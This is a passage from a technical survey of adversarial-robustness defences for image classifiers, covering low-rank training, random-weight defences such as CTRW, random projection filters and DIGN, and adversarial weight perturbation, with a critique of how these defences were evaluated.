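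The results for RankMin are more consistent. It lowered the robust accuracy of every adversarially trained network by 0.9 to 2.0 points, and clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points. A network that has low rank from the start of training might behave differently from one that loses rank in the last few epochs.

With ordinary training, RankMax lowered robust accuracy on all four networks, and by 10 to 12.5 points on CIFAR-10. This is harder to explain, but one possible cause is that normalisation layers rescale each layer's output, so cutting the largest singular values makes the small ones relatively larger. If those small values belong to directions that real images rarely use, RankMax would strengthen the directions that the attacker exploits.

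### Condition number

Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, argue that low-rank training makes networks less robust, because of what it does to the remaining singular values. They measure this with the condition number κ, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. For an image x and a change δ, a single layer satisfies

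$$\frac{\|W\delta\|}{\|Wx\|} \;\le\; \kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|}, \qquad \kappa(W)=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

so κ limits how much the layer can magnify a relative change. The toy matrix has κ = 6/2 = 3. The worst case is an image along the weakly stretched direction and a change along the strongly stretched one. The input (1, −1) gives (2, −2), and the change (0.1, 0.1) adds (0.6, 0.6), so a 10% change in the input becomes a 30% change in the output. If training increases the larger singular value from 6 to 10, κ becomes 5 and the same change has a 50% effect. In a deep network the condition numbers multiply, along with similar factors for the activation functions. Three layers like the original toy matrix could magnify a change 27 times, and three like the inflated one 125 times.

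Low-rank training can raise a matrix's condition number, even though removing small singular values from a finished matrix lowers it, because training continues to change the values that remain. If a component is the product of two vectors, the gradient for each vector is proportional to the length of the other, so larger components grow faster. When the vectors have equal lengths and the loss pulls equally on both components, one of size 6 grows three times as fast as one of size 2. This is one likely cause of the rise in condition number, though not every low-rank method trains its factors this way. In Savostianova and colleagues' experiments on a small convolutional network, the condition numbers of low-rank layers rose sharply during training, while those of the full-rank network grew moderately.

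The inequality assumes that the image lies entirely in directions to which the layer still responds, which can fail for low-rank layers. Deleting the smaller component of the toy matrix lowers κ to 1, the best possible value. But the input (1, −0.9) then gives only (0.3, 0.3), and adding (0.01, 0.01) to that input, a change of about 1%, changes the output by 20%. A low condition number therefore does not guarantee that a layer of reduced rank is stable.

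### Evening out the singular values

In *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025) keep the layers at low rank and add a penalty for unequal singular values. They write a layer as W = USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length one, so the small r × r matrix S has the same nonzero singular values as W. The penalty is

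$$\mathcal R(S) = \|S^\top S - \alpha^2 I\|, \qquad \alpha^2 = \frac1r\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

which is zero only when all the singular values are equal. They also prove that

$$\kappa(S) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal R(S)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\min}^2}\right)$$

The bound is useful only when the singular values are nearly equal. For singular values of 6 and 2, the penalty is 22.6 and the bound is 55, far above the true value of 3. For 6 and 5, the penalty is 7.8 and the bound is 1.25, close to the true value of 1.2.

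This penalty raises effective rank, whereas Langenberg and colleagues recommend lowering it. The factorisation keeps the number of components low, but for a given number of components, effective rank is highest when all the singular values are equal, which the penalty encourages. Papers that appear to contradict each other about "low rank" may therefore be changing different things.

Each training step first adds new directions from the gradient to U and V, which doubles the rank. Several updates then change only S, with the penalty included. Finally, the method removes the smallest singular values, which sets each layer's rank during training. In convolutional layers, the method factorises only the two channel modes.

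The main tests use UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes. On VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, the results form a two-by-two comparison of low rank and the penalty:

| Network | Weights removed | Clean | Attack, ε = 0.1 | Attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rank | 0% | 94.40% | 76.40% | 54.96% |
| Full rank, with penalty | 0% | 92.51% | 86.32% | 68.01% |
| Low rank | 95.3% | 93.92% | 72.41% | 43.39% |
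| Low rank, with penalty | 95.8% | 94.61% | 78.68% | 53.30% |

At the larger budget, low rank costs 11.6 points without the penalty and 14.7 with it. The penalty adds 13.1 points to the full-rank network and 9.9 to the low-rank one. It makes the compressed network about as robust as the ordinary one, which is impressive for a network with 4% of the weights. But the full-rank network with the penalty is much more robust than either, so the low rank itself contributes nothing to the improvement. (The paper also gives the clean accuracy of the ordinary network as 92.40%, which would mean that the penalty cost it nothing.)

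The singular values changed as the theory predicts. In one layer, the ordinary network's singular values ranged from 0.94 to 1.86 (condition number 1.97). With unpenalised low-rank training, they ranged from 0.82 to 2.78 (condition number 3.38). But the bound for a whole network is far too loose to predict accuracy. If all 13 convolutional layers had these condition numbers, their product would be about 6,800 for the ordinary network and 7.6 million for the low-rank one, yet the networks' accuracies differ by less than 12 points.

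The attack was also mild, because it takes a single step and scales the gradient so that only the most sensitive pixel value moves by the full ε. Schotthöfer and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the best one for each attack, which favours their method. On the full-rank network, a penalty strength of 0.01 gave lower accuracy than no penalty, while 0.1 gave the large gain in the table.

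With PGD on CIFAR-10, the penalty helped much less. At ε = 0.1, VGG16 had 63.0% accuracy at full rank, 59.3% at low rank and 62.6% at low rank with the penalty. At ε = 0.3, the figures were 29.9%, 15.0% and 16.6%, so reducing the rank cut robust accuracy by almost half with or without the penalty.

Savostianova and colleagues' own method forces every singular value into a narrow band. In the same comparison, it kept about 54% accuracy at ε = 0.3 with half the weights removed, but only 18–24% with 80% removed. The 54% would be remarkable for a network trained without attacks, but it needs checking with AutoAttack because accuracy fell by only about four points as ε rose from 0.16 to 0.3, while the ordinary network lost 18 points.

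### A controlled test of random rank

Defensive tensorization is claimed to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 0% to 42.9%, and no fixed network with low-rank weights comes close to that gain. Low rank alone usually made the networks above slightly less robust, and sometimes much less, so it probably does not explain the gain. A more plausible explanation is that random masks penalise a network for relying on a few large components, which might make its singular values more equal. If so, random rank reduction could improve the classifier in the same way as the spectral penalty, without randomness at test time, but nobody appears to have checked this.

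A proper test would first match the fixed network's rank to the random network's average rank. If a mode has 64 vectors and each survives with probability 0.8, about 51 survive on average, so the fixed network should have rank 51 in that mode. Masking only the channel modes would make the match easier, because a 3 × 3 kernel has at most three vectors for its rows, and the average of 2.4 survivors is not a possible rank for a fixed network. A second control could draw one set of masks before training and never change it, which would remove the same kind of components as in the random network but without fresh randomness.

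Matching the singular values is harder because every mask changes them. The full toy matrix has a condition number of 3, but deleting either component leaves a condition number of 1. Components can also overlap and partly cancel, and deleting one then increases the largest singular value. A practical approach would be to compare the random network's unmasked weights with a fixed network whose spectral penalty is tuned to give similar singular values in each layer. If the two are equally robust, the masks were only an indirect way to even out the singular values.

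The networks' clean accuracy has to match too, since RankMin lost about a point of clean accuracy along with its robustness, and defensive tensorization lost more than five points at its heaviest setting. The tester should then rescale any unmasked weights and run AutoAttack on all the networks with their masks off or frozen. The tester should also run an averaging attack on the random network with its masks on. If the random network beats the fixed controls with its masks off, random rank has improved training, but if it beats them only with its masks on, the gain comes from randomness at test time.

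## Random weights designed to make gradients disagree

Three recent defences deliberately weaken the attacker's gradients, which in most of the defences so far was a side effect of using random weights. Constrained trainable random weights (CTRW) and random projection filters redraw part of a network's first layer for every image, while DIGN adds noise to the image and trains the network to handle the noise. All three are meant to make gradients differ so much between random draws that an attack built on one draw fails on the next.

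### Noise with a minimum size

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, multiply the input of one layer, entry by entry, by random weights

$$w = \mu + \sigma \odot \delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

where every weight has its own learned mean and standard deviation. When they left σ free, training pushed most of the standard deviations towards zero, much as it shrank the noise in PNI. The resulting ResNet-18 had 54.59% accuracy under PGD, hardly better than the 52.16% of plain adversarial training. CTRW therefore sets a lower bound on the sum of the standard deviations, to keep the gradients different, and an upper bound, to keep the predictions accurate.

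The gradient with respect to the layer's input is w multiplied by the gradient arriving from the later layers. If that later gradient is the same for two draws, the angle between the two input gradients depends mainly on the angle between the two sets of weights. Ma and colleagues assume that it is nearly the same whenever the outputs are nearly the same. (DIGN is a counterexample, since its predictions agree across draws while its gradients do not.) For an attacker's draw w and a number α below zero, their first lemma requires

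$$\sum_i \sigma_i \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon' - \sum_i \mu_i}{\alpha \sum_i |w_i|}$$

where ε′ is close to zero. It then promises that the cosine between w and a fresh draw is close to zero or negative with probability at least Φ(α), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution.

This lemma cannot be right as printed. A counterexample has 100 weights, all with μ = σ = 1, and an attacker's draw in which every weight is 1. With ε′ = 0, the condition holds for α = −0.01, so the cosine should be around zero or lower at least 49.6% of the time. But the inner product with a fresh draw has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the cosine is typically about 0.7. The proof replaces the standard deviation of the inner product with a much larger quantity, which makes the condition far too easy to meet.

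The upper bound limits the noise that reaches the last layer, σ′:

$$\sum_i \sigma'_i \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_y}{\beta\,(x^{n-1}\cdot W^n)}$$

The product in brackets is the score of the correct class. By the second lemma, the score under one draw is less than a small amount ε_y above the score under another with probability at least Φ(β/√2). In the experiments β = 0.01, which gives 50.3%. Both scores come from the same distribution, so the first is below the second half the time whatever the noise level, and the guarantee improves on that by only 0.3 percentage points.

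The bounds work as a rough guide to how much noise to use. With |α| = 0.001, the lower bound simplifies to 1,000, and Ma and colleagues estimate the upper bound at about 2,400. Raising the sum from 1 to 1,024 increased accuracy under PGD from 54.59% to 67.72%, and the best value they tried was 2,048. Without the lower bound, the cosine between draws never fell below 0.78. With it, 46% of the cosines on CIFAR-10 were small enough to count as a success, slightly fewer than the lemma guarantees. Cosines this low imply that the learned means are tiny compared with the noise, which makes the network's 83.69% clean accuracy rather surprising.

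Learning the standard deviations matters much less than keeping them large. Fixing σ at the lower bound gave 67.75% under PGD, and learning it gave 69.48%.

CTRW worked best with its random weights at the input to the first convolutional layer, where they apparently multiply the image's pixel values. Despite its name, this version is therefore close to a defence that randomises the image. Putting the weights in the layer's filters instead reduced clean accuracy to 68.11% and accuracy under PGD to 55.34%.

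Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw w once and run ten steps of PGD against that network.
2. Draw w again and update the network, including μ and σ, on the attacked images.
3. If the sum of the standard deviations has fallen below the lower bound, raise them.

The main tests again use one draw of w for all the attack's steps and another to classify the attacked image. Ma and colleagues explain that this turns a white-box attack into a black-box one, which they present as the strength of the defence. But an attacker who knows the defence also knows that w will change, so they have no reason to optimise against a single draw.

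### Random projection filters

The convolutional counterpart, *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (Dong and Xu, 2023), replaces three quarters of the filters in the first convolutional layer (48 of 64 in ResNet-18) with untrained random filters. Each pass redraws every entry of these filters from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/r², where r is the filter width. The remaining filters are trained as usual.

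A network can work with random filters because many random projections together roughly preserve the geometry of their inputs, a result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For an image x and another image y, a random filter F satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,\langle F * x,\; F * y\rangle = \langle x, y\rangle$$

so the average over enough filters is close to the original inner product. Dong and Xu extend this to layers that mix random and trained filters, and derive a minimum number of random ones. The minimum rises with the size of the trained filters, which is why they penalise large trained weights more heavily than usual.

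The theorem helps explain why ResNet-18 still classified 73.60% of clean images correctly when every filter in its first layer was random. The theorem explains much less about robustness to attacks, because a projection that preserves the difference between two photographs also preserves the difference between a photograph and its adversarial version.

The placement of the random filters again had a large effect. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.57% with them in the second layer, 53.39% in the sixth and 48.06% in the fourteenth, where there was almost no gain over adversarial training. Dong and Xu attribute the decline to deeper layers having more filters, which raises the number of random filters that the theorem requires.

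### Stronger attacks, higher accuracy

Both papers compare their defence with the same adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and use separate draws for the attack and the final classification.

| Network | Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| ResNet-18 | Random projection filters | 83.79% | 62.71% | 61.27% | 64.38% |
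| ResNet-18 | CTRW | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |
| WideResNet-34 | Adversarial training | 85.27% | 60.65% | 55.06% | 52.24% |
| WideResNet-34 | Random projection filters | | 63.95% | 63.71% | 68.71% |
| WideResNet-34 | CTRW | 85.87% | 66.72% | 71.34% | 74.23% |

On the wide network, CTRW's lead over adversarial training is 6.07 points under FGSM, 16.28 under PGD and 21.99 under AutoAttack. Ma's follow-up thesis, *On Adversarial Defense of Constrained Trainable Random Weight Sampling* (2024), summarises the gains as 16–17 points under PGD and 22–25 under AutoAttack. The fixed networks' accuracy falls from FGSM to PGD to AutoAttack, as expected when the attacks get stronger, but CTRW's accuracy rises, so FGSM, the weakest attack, reduces its accuracy the most.

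AutoAttack should do at least as well as 20 steps of plain PGD. The most likely reason for the reversal is that every attack targeted one draw of the random weights. A single gradient step uses only coarse information about the attacked network, and much of that probably holds for other draws. A longer attack can exploit details that disappear when the weights change. AutoAttack also stops modifying an image once it fools the attacked draw, when continuing a little longer might have made the image fool other draws too. Dong and Xu describe AutoAttack as an ensemble of four attacks, which matches the version for fixed networks.

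DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point across a decision boundary with no limit on the size of the perturbation, shows the same problem in an extreme form. It reduced accuracy to 0.35% on the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but only to 79.43% with random projection filters and 82.45% with CTRW. An attack with no limit can in principle fool any of these networks, but DeepFool stopped just past the boundary for one draw of the random weights, and the boundary moved when the weights were drawn again.

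An adapted attack would instead look for one perturbation that works on average over many draws. Ma and colleagues partly test this in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints* (2023). They call the test EOT, but it uses a single new draw at each PGD step and does no averaging. They also retrained the ResNet-18 with the same change. Its lead over adversarial training fell from 17.3 points to 6.8, and they report a drop of 13.4 points from the original result. The 6.8-point lead implies about 59% accuracy and the 13.4-point drop about 56%, so one of these figures is probably wrong. They explain that drawing new weights at each step brings the attack's gradient closer to the gradient at test time, as an attack on a random network should.

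So the mildest adaptation removed more than half of the gain. Averaging 20 or 100 draws at each step would probably remove more. The cleverhans blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) reports that averaging helps only against defences that are random enough, and that ordinary attacks with more steps already do well against the rest. CTRW's lower bound is meant to make it random enough. Its accuracy stayed within a point of 69% in a test with up to 100 steps, but this doesn't show that it resists attacks using many draws, because all the steps refined an attack on the same draw.

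The mismatch in attacks also affects the comparison with PNI. Under PGD on ResNet-20, the supplements list accuracies of 45.90% for PNI, 60.94% for random projection filters and 66.28% for CTRW. But He and colleagues had attacked PNI with new noise at every step, and the same change to the attack lowered CTRW's accuracy by about 13 points.

Under Square Attack, CTRW kept 77.73% accuracy and Dong and Xu report 76.56% for random projection filters, compared with 54–55% for adversarial training. These black-box results have a similar weakness, because neither supplement mentions averaging the scores over repeated queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that averaging five or ten queries weakens random defences even when the total number of queries stays the same, although its own defence still did better than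 the others it tested.

### Random filters without the randomness

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* includes an experiment that could have separated the two effects. It trained 11 networks, each with its own random filters drawn once and never changed, and took a majority vote. It compared this fixed classifier with a vote over 30 fresh draws of the original defence:

| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
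|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 11 fixed networks | 86.03% | 66.00% | 63.02% | 66.96% |
| Vote over 30 fresh draws | 85.80% | 64.52% | 62.49% | 65.91% |

The fixed classifier is slightly more robust than the random one, even though it has no fresh randomness to confuse an attacker. However, AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by almost four points less than 20 steps of PGD does, which should not happen with a correct attack on a fixed classifier. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so the attacks may have targeted something other than the vote, such as one of its members. An attacker could average the class probabilities of the 11 networks and run AutoAttack on the average, with no sampling. If accuracy stayed at 66.96% under that attack, random filters would have improved the classifier itself.

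### DIGN: noise on the image and a trained response

DIGN starts from a WideResNet-28-4 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. Ye and colleagues freeze this network and insert 3,600 tiny networks called adapters, one for each channel at each activation function. Each adapter takes a single activation and adds a learned correction to it. The adapters add about 6% more parameters to the network.

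Training then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels) to the image and adjusts only the adapters. The attack used in training averages its gradient over four draws. After training, Ye and colleagues add a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour. They apply it 50 times to the noisy image before classification.

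The finished system kept 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack's random mode. The original network, which has no randomness, kept 46.99% under the version for fixed networks. As noted earlier, the gain depends on the noise: without the noise or the filter, accuracy was 37.38%. To see what the adapters had changed, Ye and colleagues took 100 images, computed the input gradient under 32 noise draws for each one, and measured the cosine between every pair of gradients. The training did not explicitly ask for different gradients, but it produced them:

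| Network, no filter | Average cosine between draws | AutoAttack, 20 draws | Estimated cosine of a 20-draw average with the true mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network plus noise | 0.43 | 39.04% | 0.97 |
| Noise and adapters, all trained together | 0.51 | 45.95% | 0.98 |
| DIGN | 0.001 | 69.99% | 0.14 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the cosines, assuming that all draws have gradients of similar length. It suggests that the three networks did not face equally strong attacks. Averaging 20 draws gives almost the exact mean gradient for the first two networks, but the average for DIGN is still mostly noise. For DIGN, it would take about 1,050 draws per step to reduce the expected squared error to the squared length of the mean gradient.

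Ye and colleagues tried up to 30 draws, and accuracy without the filter was still falling at 30. By the same calculation, the attack's cosine with the true mean gradient rose only from 0.07 with 5 draws to 0.17 with 30, so most of the possible improvement in the attack would require more than 30 draws.

With the filter, accuracy fell from 80.49% to 79.67% and levelled off after ten draws. Ye and colleagues interpret this as greater stability against averaging. The gradient through 50 rounds of filtering may also be of little use to the attacker, in which case averaging more copies of it would not help. The cosines cannot show which explanation is right, because they come from the unfiltered network.

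Two further attacks support the second reading. One switched the noise off while computing the attack and, in the backward pass only, treated the filter as if it left the image unchanged. It reduced accuracy to 75.81%. The other, the black-box Square Attack, averaged 20 passes for each score, used up to 5,000 scores per image, and reduced accuracy to 75.69%. Ye and colleagues count the closeness of both results to AutoAttack's 76.11% as support for the defence, but AutoAttack's running tally measures accuracy differently. PGD with the exact gradient and 20 draws left accuracy at 79.57%, measured over fresh draws as for Square Attack. The black-box attack and the approximate gradient therefore each lowered accuracy almost four points further than the exact gradient did. These are two of the usual signs that a gradient attack is failing, and the approximate-gradient attack resembles the one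 that finally broke SAP.

The attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length look weaker still. With a limit of 0.5, PGD reduced the original network's accuracy from 82.19% to 58.18%, but DIGN's accuracy fell only from 82.31% to 82.22%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, DIGN's accuracy was 42.30% on clean images and 42.32% under this attack.

DIGN's accuracy stayed far above that of the original network under Square Attack, which used a reasonable amount of averaging. The noise-free attack also shows that perturbations computed without noise often fail once the noise returns. Neither result establishes 76% robustness, but both favour DIGN, which did not collapse under the first adapted attack.

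### Whether a shared perturbation exists

An attacker facing any of these defences needs one perturbation that fools the model on most draws of the weights. A large angle between gradients could mean that such a perturbation is rare or weak, as the designers infer, but it could equally mean that one exists and is hard to find.

Networks A and B from the discussion of random ensembles have perpendicular gradients. Their scores are 1.5 + δ₁ + δ₂ and 1.5 − δ₁ + δ₂, with each change between −1 and 1, and no perturbation fools both. Lowering the constant in each score from 1.5 to 0.8 leaves the gradients unchanged, with a cosine of zero, but the margins are now small enough that the change (0, −1) gives both networks a score of −0.2 and fools them.

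With many draws, the length of the mean gradient matters as well. Ye and colleagues give the most that a shared perturbation can add to the average loss, if the loss is linear over the budget:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb E_\xi\,\langle g_\xi, \delta\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|\mathbb E_\xi\, g_\xi\|_1$$

where g_ξ is the gradient under noise draw ξ. If the attacker could use a different perturbation for every draw, the increase would be ε times the average of ‖g_ξ‖₁. Cosines of 0.001 suggest that the first quantity is only about 3% of the second for DIGN.

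The mean gradient can end up 3% as long as a single draw's gradient in two ways. Suppose the gradient of an ordinary network has length 1. One defence might keep each draw's gradient at length 1 and shrink the mean to 0.03. A shared perturbation would then do about 30 times less damage, at least for small changes, and more computing would not help the attacker. Another defence might leave the mean at length 1 and add so much variation that each draw's gradient has length 32. The cosines would be the same, but the best shared perturbation would be as damaging as before, and the attacker would need about 1,000 draws to estimate its direction. Both defences would do equally well in a test with 20 draws. Measuring the length of the mean gradient before and after the defence would help to distinguish them. The cosines that Ye and colleagues report do not measure length.

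Some of the evidence points towards the second case. Without noise, DIGN is almost ten points less robust than the network it started from, so each attack has more to exploit once the noise is gone. Its unfiltered accuracy also kept falling as the number of draws increased. *DRIFT*, which explicitly trains its random filters to have different gradients, behaves the same way. Even at a budget of one brightness level, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered its accuracy by 5.8 points.

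CTRW provides a more direct test. Ma and colleagues trained a version on clean images only, and its accuracy under a PGD attack was 3.44%. They apparently ran the attack in the usual way, with one draw of the weights for the attack and another for classification. Almost every perturbation that worked on the first draw therefore also worked on the second, which CTRW was designed to prevent. Random weights alone did very little to stop perturbations transferring, and the much better results in the main table also depend on adversarial training.

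*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* argues for the other side, on the grounds that the attacker and the defender use different draws. Averaging hardly helped the attacker, whose direction was only slightly more correlated with the best one for the defender's draw than two unrelated draws were with each other. But low correlation is unavoidable when single gradients vary this much. With DIGN's cosines, even the exact mean gradient would have a cosine of only about 0.03 with the gradient of a new draw, and it would still be the best shared direction for a small change. As with random ensembles, robustness depends on how many draws the best shared perturbation can fool.

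A test with many random draws on a small set of images would settle much of this. A thousand draws at each of 100 steps would require 100,000 gradients per image, or ten million for 100 images. Ye and colleagues measured 1.36 milliseconds to classify one image with DIGN on an H100, a data-centre GPU. If a gradient takes three times as long, the test would take about 11 hours on one such GPU, and less if it processed images in batches. That is a lot of computing for a routine benchmark, but not for someone with a serious reason to fool the classifier.

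### What happened to similar defences

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on CTRW, random projection filters or DIGN. The closest precedent is BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations to each image. Ye and colleagues cite its finding that gradients from successive PGD steps were nearly perpendicular. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* built a carefully tuned defence of the same type and attacked it with methods from transfer attacks and optimisation with noisy gradients. The defence had almost no robustness on larger photographs, although it had looked strong under the standard averaging attack. Nearly perpendicular gradients therefore did not rule out a perturbation that works across random draws in that case.

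*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) attacked a random defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 62% to 11.3%. The main step was to attack a copy without the operation that combined the predictions, because that operation masked the gradients. Images from that attack alone reduced accuracy to 20–30%. The remaining drop came from using up to 400 steps, up to 100 draws per step and a different loss. A similar attack is worth trying on DIGN's filter, with many more draws than in the noise-free version that Ye and colleagues tried.

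In *Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) build randomness into convolutions that can read from shifted positions in the image. They argue that adding noise to the data makes a defence too sensitive to the noise settings and lowers clean accuracy.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine random projection filters with convolutions that cannot magnify a change in their input. This lets them prove that no change below a certain Euclidean length alters the prediction, and such a proof would hold no matter how misleading the gradients were. To cover every perturbation of eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10, however, the proof would have to include changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than three times the limit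 in DIGN's tests.

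## Weight perturbation used only during adversarial training

Most of the defences described so far stay random when they classify images. A smaller group perturbs the weights only during adversarial training and produces a fixed network, so the standard version of AutoAttack is a fair test. These methods usually gain about one point of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and occasionally about three.

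### Weight noise as a penalty on curvature

Add an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to every weight, and call the list of draws u. For small noise, a Taylor expansion of the loss around w gives

$$L(w+u) \approx L(w) + u^\top \nabla L(w) + \tfrac12\, u^\top H u$$

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Now average over draws. The middle term disappears because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, products of two different draws also average to zero, while each squared draw averages σ². This leaves

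$$\mathbb E\,[L(w+u)] \approx L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace, tr(H), is the same sum of second derivatives that made PNI shrink its noise. With a fixed noise size, training can lower the penalty only by finding a flat minimum, meaning weights around which the loss curves less.

For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss has two minima. Near w = 0 the loss is 0.10 + 50w², with a second derivative of 100. Near w = 3 it is 0.12 + ½(w − 3)², with a second derivative of 1.

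| Noise σ | Expected loss at the sharp minimum | Expected loss at the flat minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.125 |

Without noise the sharp minimum is slightly better. Once σ exceeds about 0.02, the flat one is.

The usual argument for flat minima is that the loss on new images follows a slightly different curve from the loss on training images. If the curve moves sideways by 0.05, the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.225 at the sharp minimum and from 0.12 to 0.121 at the flat one. The same reasoning applies when L is the loss on attacked images.

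Adversarial training leaves a large gap between accuracy on attacked training images and accuracy on attacked test images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) adversarially trained an 18-layer ResNet for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The network classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. This is called robust overfitting. The standard remedy is early stopping, which selects the version of the network from the epoch with the highest accuracy on attacked held-out images.

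### Moving the weights in the worst direction

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, replaces the random u with the most harmful change v:

$$\min_w\; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|}\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(w+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here l stands for a layer, so no layer's weights can move by more than a fraction γ of their length. The main experiments use γ = 0.005. Each training step has three parts:

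1. Run ten steps of PGD on the images against the current weights w.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss over the whole batch. This gives v.
3. Compute the gradient at w + v, but apply the resulting update to w.

At a minimum of the loss, a worst-case weight change of length r raises the loss by about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, which is the curvature in the steepest-curving direction. A random change of the same length raises it by ½r² times the average eigenvalue. Suppose a network has a million weights and its loss curves in only ten directions, each with a second derivative of 100. The largest eigenvalue is then 100 and the average is 0.001, so random noise has to be about 300 times longer to raise the loss by the same amount. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) measured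 a length ratio of roughly 100 in ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues tested AWP on wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, in combination with several forms of adversarial training:

| Training method | Clean | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART (more weight on misclassified images) | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
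| Pre-training on other images | 87.89% | 88.33% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST (extra unlabelled images) | 89.69% | 88.25% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP helps in every row. The gain is smallest with RST, perhaps because extra images already reduce the overfitting that AWP is meant to prevent.

They also compared AWP directly with random weight noise on an 18-layer ResNet. Random noise clearly raised the adversarial loss only at γ = 1, where the noise has the same norm as the weights. Training with random noise made no real difference to robust accuracy on test images up to γ = 0.3, and lowered it from γ = 0.6. At γ = 1 the loss around the final weights was about as flat as with AWP, but robust accuracy still fell because the noise was so large that the network could no longer fit the attacked training images. The experiment covers only one network and one dataset, but it is the most direct test of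 the simplest idea, adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training and removing it afterwards, and it showed no benefit.

Early stopping provides much of the same benefit as AWP. Against 20-step PGD, AWP raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73% at the last epoch, but only from 52.79% to 55.39% at the best epoch. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found smaller gains against AutoAttack. AWP was 8.5 points ahead of plain adversarial training without early stopping and one point ahead with it. The one-point difference is within sampling error for the 1,000 test images used.

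### Randomised adversarial training

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, get an improvement from random noise. They start from TRADES, and for every batch draw one random u with σ = 0.01 and run ten steps of PGD against the network with weights w + u. This noise is not obviously small, since Wu and colleagues found weights between roughly −0.04 and 0.04 in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet.

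The update does not use w + u directly. If p(w) is the prediction on the clean image, the Taylor expansion is

$$p(w+u) \approx p(w) + \nabla p(w)^\top u + \tfrac12\,u^\top \nabla^2 p(w)\,u$$

and the prediction on the attacked image, q(w), has the same form. The training loss compares p and q term by term. The zeroth term compares the predictions themselves, as TRADES does. The first compares how the two predictions respond to a small change in the weights, and the second compares their curvature. Jin and colleagues give the last two terms strengths of η and η/2, and leave out higher terms to save computing time.

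The first term has an effect here even though it vanished from the expected loss above. Take a single output and measure the difference D = p − q by its square. Applying the trace formula to D² gives

$$\mathbb E\,[D(w+u)^2] \approx D^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla D\|^2 + \sigma^2 D\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 D)$$

The middle term is zero only if the clean and attacked images respond identically to every small change in the weights.

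The step from the noisy loss to three separate terms is less sound. Jin and colleagues justify it with the inequality L(Σxᵢ, Σyᵢ) ≤ ΣL(xᵢ, yᵢ), which they attribute to Jensen's inequality, but that applies to averages, and the version for sums can fail. For example, if the zeroth-order and first-order parts of two predictions each differ by 1 and the totals differ by 2, the squared error is 4 for the totals but only 2 for the parts combined. The method is best seen as TRADES with two extra penalties inspired by the noise, with strengths found by trial.

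| Network and dataset | Starting method | Clean | Clean, with both terms | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.65% | 85.98% | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.17% | 86.12% | 56.2% | 57.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.22% | 62.93% | 26.9% | 27.9% |
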